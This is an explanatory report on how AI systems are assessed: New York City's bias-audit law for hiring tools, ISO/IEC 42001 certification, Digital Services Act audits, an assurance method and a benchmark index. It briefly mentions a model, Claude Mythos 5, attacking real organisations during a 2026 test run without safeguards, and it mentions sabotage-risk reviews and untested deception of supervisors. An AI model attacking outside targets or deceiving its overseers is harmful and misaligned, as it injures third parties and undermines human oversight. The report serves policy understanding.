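METR could examine Anthropic's models because the company agreed to it, but employers in New York City who screen job applicants with software have less choice about audits. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. City officials specified the calculations the auditor must perform, and anyone can look them up.

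### From outside tests to a legal duty

The method comes from outside tests for discrimination, such as one in which researchers sent employers invented résumés. Computer scientists later applied such tests to software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They gathered pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by gender and skin tone, and ran them through each product. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. An average for all women, or for all darker-skinned people, would have hidden part of that gap.

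Buolamwini and Gebru did not need the companies' permission, since any customer could submit a photograph. A 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions with smaller gaps between groups. Publicity seems to have been enough to make the companies change their products, and the New York law relies on publicity too. But outsiders cannot test a hiring tool this way, because only employers and software vendors know who applied and whom the tool turned down. The law therefore makes the employer responsible for getting the audit done.

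### Which tools, auditors and data

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a score, classification or recommendation that will "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, limits that phrase to three situations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023): the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a manager's judgement.

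Whether a tool meets this definition depends as much on how the employer uses it as on the software itself. If a company gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, the tool falls outside the law, but if the company reverses the weights, the same tool needs a yearly audit.

Screening at an early stage counts as an employment decision, even if a person makes the final choice. But DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers for employers, exempts software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. A tool that keeps a group from hearing about a vacancy may therefore not need an audit.

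An auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement and must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, whereas California has opted for a register. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, but the employer is still responsible for making sure one took place.

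Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. They may pool records from several employers who use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead but must explain where the test data came from. DCWP sets no standard for test data and lets the auditor decide what counts as statistically significant. But it forbids auditors to infer an applicant's sex or race, for instance from a name, so the audit can include only applicants whose demographic details are on record.

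The employer must publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the rates, ratios and number of applicants for each group. The summary must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown and the date the employer started using the tool. It must stay online for at least six months after the tool's last use. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

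### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate how often the tool favours each group.

*Selection rate = number of people selected from a group ÷ number of applicants in that group*

*Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 120 of the men and 63 of the women for an interview. The selection rates are 30% for men and 21% for women. Men have the highest rate, so their impact ratio is 1.00, and the ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.70. The auditor must repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women, which would catch a gap like the one in *Gender Shades*.

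Some tools give applicants a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and works out what share of each group scored above it. This share, the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate in the formula. If 220 of the 400 men (55%) and 130 of the 300 women (about 43%) score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 0.79.

The audit divides applicants at the median score, but employers rarely want half of them. Suppose this employer interviews only the 70 highest-scoring applicants, 56 men and 14 women. That is 14% of the men and under 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33. The audit would still report 0.79 because it doesn't account for the employer's cut-off.

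When a group is small, a single selection can also change its ratio substantially. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90. DCWP lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they justify the omission and still publish the group's numbers and rate. This avoids drawing conclusions from a few people, but the smallest minorities often get no ratio.

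### A measurement without a pass mark

The employer with a ratio of 0.70 may keep using the tool as long as it publishes the figure. DCWP's guidance to employers confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer that publishes nothing breaks the law even if its tool treats everybody alike.

The law calls the auditor's calculation an audit, but if an audit must compare its results with a baseline, as Mökander holds, the calculation is only an evaluation. The law does set criteria, but they apply to the employer, who must obtain the calculation, publish it and notify applicants.

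People often use a federal guideline, the four-fifths rule, as the missing pass mark. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.70 falls below that threshold, and 0.82 does not. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio gives the agency reason to investigate, but a high ratio does not prove that an employer has acted lawfully.

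The guideline's future is uncertain. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcement based on disparate impact, meaning unequal results regardless of the employer's intent, contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. If federal agencies take that view, they will be less likely to investigate a bad ratio. The city's requirement to publish the ratio does not depend on the federal guideline, and the city's law expressly preserves applicants' right to sue.

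That right gives employers a reason not to publish. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and point out that a discrimination case can cost far more. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to risk the fine rather than post evidence that could help someone sue.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

To find out how many employers had complied, Wright and colleagues trained 155 students at Cornell University to search as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students looked at the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

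The researchers found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers in their sample and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the sample came from a list of companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also added employers they already knew had published audits, so 18 out of 391 probably overstates how common published audits were.

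The roughly 95% of these employers without a published audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might have no published audit because it does not use such a tool, because it gives the tool's score too little weight to come under the law, or because it has never heard of the law. It might also have paid for an audit and hidden it. Outsiders do not know which employers the law covers, so they can count those that comply but not those that violate it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

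Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths guideline. Several said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post the audits. Auditors have an interest in portraying their work as necessary, but they have less obvious reason to invent clients who broke the law after hiring them. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

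### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied a larger collection of audits. The team, which included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool and position. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

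This result differs from the nine low ratios out of 386 because the two studies counted different things. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, and an average report had about 30 of them. Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio, and the more groups an audit compares, the more likely one is to fall below the threshold, sometimes by chance. Neither figure is an estimate of how many hiring tools in New York discriminate, since both come only from employers and vendors who chose to publish.

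Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those whose details were known. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. In the invented example, suppose another 50 people had applied without stating their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected every one, it would have selected 63 of 350 women, or 18%. If it selected all 50, the figure would be 113 of 350, or about 32%. With the men's rate unchanged at 30%, the true ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.08.

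On this assumption, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could test might really have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the share fell to 28%, which still makes a published ratio of 0.85 much less reassuring.

About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will usually show little difference between groups, even if the real tool is biased. In another report, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

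Pooling can hide discrimination even when all the records are real. DCWP does not require employers who pool their records to have used the tool for the same type of job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse work, and the same numbers apply for office work. If a tool selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women for the warehouse, and the reverse for the office, the combined ratio is 1.00, although women were half as likely as men to be selected for the warehouse and men half as likely as women for the office. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study of this general problem, in which tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. Readers of the published reports often cannot check for it, because 62% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined did not identify the job.

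Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. One auditor announced that tools had "passed", even where it lacked demographic details for most applicants. The law sets no pass mark, so the auditor must have used its own. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

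### The Comptroller audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors examined the city department's supervision of employers, not the hiring tools or, for the most part, the employers themselves. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that they called the enforcement "ineffective".

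DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors tested how the city handled them. They called 311, the city's line for public services, with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

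A better telephone service would not solve the whole problem. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool and an explanation of the suspected violation. Applicants normally learn such details from the employer's notice. If the employer has broken the law by sending no notice, applicants may not know there is anything to complain about.

DCWP had also looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted its results. DCWP had made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the city's technology office. It had taken the 32 names from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the ACLU, so its review could not have caught an employer that had published nothing.

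Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that DCWP, which she then led, was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She also said that it had not received a significant number of complaints, but this is weak evidence of compliance, given what happened to the Comptroller's calls.

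DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included clearer complaint instructions, staff training, more help from the technology office and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, though their account reports both the promises and the refusals.

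Since then, DCWP has gained a larger budget and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and his early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. WilmerHale advises companies to list the employment decision tools they use. The added resources would make it easier for DCWP to search for violators itself, which it had refused to do under its previous leadership. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

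Illinois addresses discrimination more directly than New York City, whose law requires a measurement of bias and leaves discrimination to other laws. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use AI. The European Union treats hiring software as high-risk and requires its makers to meet certain obligations before they can sell it.

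### Hiring bias and severe risks

Suppose an employer asks a frontier model to rank applicants by their résumés and gives that ranking more weight than any other factor. The New York law very probably covers this hiring tool. An outside organisation may have spent weeks testing the same model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but the employer still needs a bias audit because those tests don't measure how the model ranks women. The bias audit would not assess the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, even if it found a perfect impact ratio.

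The two kinds of assessor also need different evidence. With good records of who applied and whom the tool selected, a bias auditor can work without the model's weights or the developer's internal documents. Those records would not help METR judge the risk of sabotage. A bias auditor counts decisions that an employer has already made and can report a ratio to two decimal places, whereas METR had to judge the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened. The ratio looks more scientific largely because the bias auditor's question is easier.

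Critics have long objected that work on catastrophic risk neglects people whom AI is harming now. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers. They wanted regulators to focus on what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and concentrating power. The same criticism applies to frontier assessments, which deal mostly with a few severe risks and do not cover job applicants rejected by a hiring tool.

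The difference in resources lends this some support. METR is fairly well funded, while DCWP had to enforce a new law on a technical subject without extra money. But METR's donations did not come from the city's budget, and it is unclear whether the donors would otherwise have spent the money on discrimination in hiring. Talk of catastrophe also does not seem to make the public care less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with survey experiments on 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained greater. The experiments measured opinion, so they cannot show how foundations or governments divide their funds.

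Hiring bias and catastrophic risks need to be assessed at different times. An auditor can study last year's hiring decisions, and a court can order compensation for people whom an employer treated unfairly, though many will never find out. An assessment meant to prevent a catastrophe can't wait for a year of records. Catastrophic risks are also less hypothetical than they were in 2023, since Claude Mythos 5 attacked real organisations during a test in July 2026. These are reasons to have specialists in severe risks, but not to treat their approval as evidence that a model is safe to use for hiring.

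The objection is strongest when many employers use products built on the same model. If that model tends to rank one group lower, it could affect applicants at all of them. A city auditor examines one tool at a time, often with incomplete records, and might see only a slightly low ratio in each. Frontier assessors have access to the shared model but usually test it for something else.

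## Certifying how a company manages AI: ISO/IEC 42001

New York's bias audit covers one hiring tool's results for past applicants. A business that wants to build a product on another company's AI often needs to know, more broadly, whether that company manages its AI work competently. In other fields, suppliers address this question with a certificate for their management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. ISO 9001 sets the requirements for managing quality, and ISO/IEC 27001 those for managing information security. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies the same approach to AI.

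A management system certificate covers how a company runs its processes, not the products it makes. Someone certifying a bakery's quality system would check that the bakery has a recipe, trains its staff to follow it and investigates complaints, without testing the bread.

### What the standard requires

ISO says the standard is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI-based products or services, so the same requirements apply to a laboratory that trains frontier models and a bank that buys a chatbot. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that an organisation must first determine its role, such as producer or user of AI, and set the scope of its management system. Senior managers then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.

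The company then deals with risk. *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a guide from Advisera, which sells compliance materials, describes three tasks. In a risk assessment, staff identify what could go wrong, how serious and how likely it is, and which risks need action. In risk treatment, they choose controls, compare them with the list in the standard's Annex A, add any that are missing and get management's approval. In an impact assessment, they consider how the AI system could affect people and society, including through misuse. According to Advisera's *What is ISO 42001?*, Annex A has 38 controls in nine sections. In a statement of applicability, the company records which of these it applies and why it leaves out the rest.

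The company also has to check itself. The summary in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists monitoring, internal audits, regular management reviews, and corrective action when something falls short.

The contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) includes safety and security, and it lists the level of automation as a source of risk. But the standard sets no maximum error rate and no limit on what a model may be able to do, so the company decides how much risk to accept.

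### From application to renewal

Companies get the certificate from a private certification body. An accreditation body, usually one per country, checks that the certifiers are competent and impartial. India's accreditation body, NABCB, has turned the rules for certifiers into a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which lets readers follow a certification from start to finish.

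The applicant first proposes a scope, which can cover only part of the company. For example, Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* presents a certificate for the Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so a company should not be able to leave out the most dangerous activity in a system and certify the rest.

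Suppose a software company applies for a certificate covering a tool that sorts insurance claims. In stage 1 of the audit, the certifier reads the company's documents, learns how the management system is supposed to work and decides whether the company is ready to continue. In stage 2, the auditors interview staff, watch them work and inspect records to find out whether the system works that way in practice. One stated aim is to confirm that the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures.

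If the company's policy calls for a bias test after every update and one update has no test on record, the auditors report a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a specific requirement. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, as it might if nobody had ever run the tests. Otherwise, it is minor. The company must analyse the cause and propose a correction. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity. For minor ones, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct them, so a newly certified company may still have known faults.

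Auditors look at samples, and the certifier must warn the client that this makes the result uncertain. For example, if the company had released 40 updates, four of them without the required test, an auditor who picked five at random would have about a 57% chance of missing all four.

People who did not carry out the audit make the final decision on certification. The certificate must give its scope, its expiry date and the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also include a statement that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services as certified.

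A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year before renewal. These audits need not cover the whole management system, but they must cover complaints, changes and the nonconformities from the previous audit. In the third year, the certifier carries out a fuller audit to decide whether the company can renew. Between audits, the company must report major changes without delay, and the certifier may visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses the regular audits.

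### Who may certify

The general rules for certifiers come from an older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI (ISO, 2025). According to NABCB's checklist, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, carry out their internal audits, or outsource the certification audit to another firm. The contents list in the preview of ISO/IEC 42006 also includes a binding annex on audit time (ISO, 2025), which makes it harder for certifiers to compete by offering shorter audits.

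Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI for at least one. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and some practice in auditing management systems. For up to two years after 2025, people may lead AI audits based on their experience of three information security audits. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, risk assessment and bias. Auditors who meet these requirements should be able to tell whether a company followed its testing procedure, but the requirements only modestly prepare them to judge whether a virology test measures a real danger. The team can bring in technical experts, who work under an auditor's direction.

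ISO/IEC 42006 gives the certifier more authority over access than METR has under its voluntary agreements. If a client says that source code, raw data or other records are too sensitive to show, the certifier decides whether it can still audit the system adequately. If it can't, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants suitable access. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and the only consequence of refusing access is that the client doesn't get the certificate.

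### Anthropic's certificate

On 13 January, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 and called itself one of the first frontier laboratories to do so. Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), issued the certificate. Schellman advertises itself in its *ISO Certificate Directory* as the first firm that ANAB accredited for this standard. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets specialised rules for certifiers, came out six months after Anthropic's announcement, so Schellman carried out the original audit before those rules were final.

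Anthropic's announcement describes the scope only as "our AI management system", without naming the products, offices or activities it covers. The certificate, available through Anthropic's Trust Center, should state the exact scope. Anyone can also ask a certifier for the scope and status of a client's certificate, although the client may restrict this information in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons.

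Anthropic's certificate still appears to be in force. In a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work, the company lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials it maintains. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) still showed the certification in December 2026, with an entry dated 21 October 2025. Neither page gives an expiry date, but on the normal three-year cycle the certificate would run until around the end of 2027.

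It supports some statements about Anthropic and none about how dangerous a particular Claude model is.

| Statement | Support from the certificate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a procedure for assessing AI risks | Good, within the certificate's scope |
| Staff follow that procedure | Moderate, because auditors check only samples |
| Anthropic tested a particular model before release | Weak, unless the auditors happened to check that release |
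| The model cannot meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon | None |
| The model is below the capability thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework | None |
| Those thresholds are in the right place | None |

The certificate also predates Claude Opus 4 and every later Claude model. This is normal, because a management system is meant to outlast individual products, and the certificate is useful to a customer who wants to know how Anthropic will handle its next release. METR, by contrast, has had to write new reviews as the models changed.

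### The expectation gap

Accountants call the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor has agreed to do the "expectation gap". For example, investors may assume that a clean audit rules out fraud, when the auditor has offered only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. EY and its partners ask policymakers to address such gaps in AI assessments. EY sells assessments, so it has a commercial reason to want buyers to trust them, as well as a legal reason to want buyers to know the limits of what it provides.

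Mökander draws on Michael Power's book *The Audit Society*, which calls financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort. If Power is right, careless reading only partly explains the gap. People also turn to an audit to stop worrying about something they cannot check, and a carefully limited conclusion does not let them.

Anthropic's own descriptions show how readers can overestimate what a certification establishes even when no one has made a false statement. Its Transparency Hub summary of voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2025) says that accredited certifications "provide independent validation of our risk frameworks". The same document describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks. A reader could easily conclude that Schellman had judged the policy's thresholds and found them sound. A management-system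 audit could at most establish that Anthropic had such a policy and followed it, and only if the policy was within the audit's scope. To Anthropic's credit, the document lists external certifications separately from external evaluations by METR and government institutes.

NABCB's checklist bars certified companies from implying that the certifier has approved a product, and it requires the certifier to act against misleading claims. But a customer who sees the words "responsible AI" beside a certificate may still assume that the product itself was approved.

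### A verdict on each legal duty

Article 37 of the EU Digital Services Act is less open to this kind of misunderstanding. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the Act, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements, explaining to users why it removed their posts, and assessing the risks that its recommendation algorithms create for society.

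The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, so a reader can learn that a platform's advertising archive complied with the law but its risk assessment did not. With ISO/IEC 42001, a company either has a certificate or does not. NABCB's checklist states that certifying a management system "is not a legal compliance audit". Certification auditors must know the laws on AI, but only to judge whether the company has a reliable way of meeting them.

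A bad result also has more public consequences under the Act. If the verdict is not fully positive, the platform has one month to explain how it will implement the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. It must later publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential information. An ISO certifier, by contrast, gives its report to the client and must keep the contents confidential unless the client makes them public.

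Neither arrangement makes the auditor fully independent of the company that pays, though the Act bars an auditor from selling related services to the platform for a year before and after the audit, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. A legal criterion also doesn't always make the auditor's job easier. Anyone can check whether an advertising archive exists, but the Act also requires platforms to reduce serious risks by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether a platform has. EY groups the Act with frameworks that examine a company's governance and controls, and in that respect audits under the Act are more like certification than a test of a model.

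### Grading a single system

ISO certifiers and auditors under the Digital Services Act both examine a company's arrangements. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a method for examining both how people built a single AI system and how well it turned out. They call this "assurance" and reserve "audit" for a check on outcomes, a narrower meaning than Brundage and colleagues give the word. The accounting firm PwC sponsored the Carnegie Mellon University centre that helped fund the work.

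The assessor first identifies the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users, as well as the people it affects. A chart shows how much responsibility each group has at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it in use. The assessor interviews people from each group and collects data, code and documents, then uses a grid to grade process and outcome separately at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The final report places the whole system in one of four categories, the lowest of which is "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This category neatly addresses a problem that troubled AI Lab Watch, because an assessor with too little access can report that without guessing how bad the hidden part is.

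Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. The first was a tool for labelling business documents that a large private firm had already abandoned, and they interviewed four of the firm's employees. The second was a tool, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people about it. They also gave six experts in assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

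The interviews showed that pressure from leaders to be seen doing something with AI had driven the private firm's project, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool would affect people who needed homes, but that user had no way to find out.

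This is encouraging evidence about the interviews but provides little evidence about the grades. The researchers did not collect outcome data such as the models' performance, so they never properly tested the half of the method that distinguishes it from a process audit. They had also used the first case to design the grid, and they interviewed no one from the communities the systems affected. Kim and colleagues describe the results as exploratory and say that proving the method effective would require a long-term comparison with other approaches.

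The experts were mostly positive but doubted that companies would volunteer. A lawyer at a car manufacturer could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Another expert thought the method less suitable for general-purpose AI. That is probably right, because the first stage examines what problem the system is meant to solve, and a frontier model is not meant to solve just one.

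### Paperwork and organisational failure

Critics say that process audits reward paperwork. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 partly support this criticism, since a company can set itself undemanding policies that are easy to follow. Staff who know that auditors will ask for records may also put more effort into the records than into the work. Kim and colleagues worry that companies could use even their own, more thorough method for "performative compliance".

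The best argument for process audits comes from the study of accidents. Mökander cites safety engineer Nancy Leveson's finding that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling mistakes, not broken components. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident partly fits this pattern. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real organisations, but people had decided to run it with internet access and without the usual safeguards. A test of the model could not have shown who approved that decision or whether they had considered what might go wrong. Similarly, a test of the document tool's accuracy would not have shown that its intended users didn't want it.

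This argument shows that somebody should examine organisations, but not that certification audits do it well. METR's reviewers caught an organisational failure, Anthropic's mistaken first answer about training pressure, because they knew what to ask for. An auditor with one year's experience of AI could easily have accepted that answer, particularly if it was properly documented.

An auditor's method matters as much as their expertise. A company can easily use paperwork to satisfy an auditor who starts from a policy and looks for matching records, but it is much harder to satisfy one who starts from something that went wrong and works backwards to find out who knew, what the procedure required and why it failed. ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be competent to trace signs of serious harm back to the relevant part of the management system in this way, but the certificate doesn't show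 which method they used. A large customer may be able to insist on reading the audit report before signing a contract, while the public normally sees only the certificate.

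## Measuring general performance: the Artificial Analysis index

Many buyers use rankings to see whether one company's model writes better software than a rival's, since a certificate for how a company manages AI doesn't cover this. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, combines a model's results on nine benchmarks into one score out of 100, called the Intelligence Index. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them.

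Artificial Analysis can test most models without the developer's permission, because anyone can pay to use them. The index has no pass mark, so a score is meaningful only when compared with other models' scores.

### Nine tests and their weights

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index on 27 October. It has four categories, each counting for a quarter of the score. The last column gives the best result at launch.

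| Category | Test and weight | What the model has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, 15% | Produce reports and other files for long business projects | 1,812 Elo (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| | AutomationBench-AA, 5% | Complete office tasks across simulated apps | 78% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| | GDP.pdf, 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents | 33% (Muse Wonder Full) |
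| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, 15% | Change real open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept the change | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 10% | Carry out software, data and security tasks by typing commands | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, 15% | Carry out scientific research tasks by typing commands | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset, 10% | Solve research-level physics problems | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) |
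| General | AA-Omniscience, 15% | Answer 3,000 factual questions without making things up | 48 points (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| | HLE-Diamond, 10% | Answer 1,000 very hard exam questions | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The index is a weighted average of test scores. Most of the scores are percentages, but AA-Briefcase uses Elo, the rating system from chess, in which a model gains points when judges prefer its work to another model's. Artificial Analysis converts the rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating of 1,812 becomes about 0.66, which adds just under ten points to the index.

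According to its published methodology, Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions and no worked examples. For tasks that take many steps, it connects the model to a harness, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The model can take up to 500 turns on a coding task. Artificial Analysis runs each task one to five times, depending on the test, and usually averages the results. For example, a model that solves a physics problem in two of five attempts scores 0.4 on it. This average, called pass@1, estimates how often a single attempt succeeds.

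Software tests can check most code, but reports and written answers need a judge, usually another AI model. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis draws its judges from panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce the advantage a model might get from a judge in its own family.

Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows that Anthropic's next model took first place in November with 65, against a median of 40 for comparable models. That score isn't comparable with the 66 that Claude Fable 5.1 received in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which came from an older and easier version of the index. An index score therefore means little without its version number. On version 5, Fable 5.1 cannot have scored more than 58, since Opus 5.5 was in the lead.

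### Who uses the ranking

VentureBeat says developers and businesses that buy AI watch the rankings closely. These businesses rarely just pick the top-ranked model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at launch, three points below Opus 5.5, but cost about an eighth as much per task. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task and takes 44 minutes, compared with a median of about 13 minutes. A company sorting thousands of customer emails a day would probably choose a cheaper, faster model, even if it is less capable.

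A single overall score also hides large differences in how well a model does different kinds of work. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26 overall, but 40.6 for knowledge work and only 13 for science. It may therefore suit a consultancy much better than a laboratory. Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for individual professions, such as law or accounting, which give more weight to the abilities each profession uses most.

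Developers benefit from a high ranking because they use benchmark scores in their marketing, as AI companies have long done. Anthropic had Artificial Analysis test Claude Fable 5 before release, so the model launched with first place already confirmed. This cooperation gives a company that ranks models a reason to stay on good terms with their developers, though it doesn't mean the score is wrong.

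### Why a high score is not a safety finding

Very little in the index concerns harm. In AutomationBench-AA, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone, and part of the AA-Omniscience score rewards a model for not inventing answers. Each of these counts for 5% of the index. No test in the index measures whether a model would deceive the people who supervise it or help someone make a weapon.

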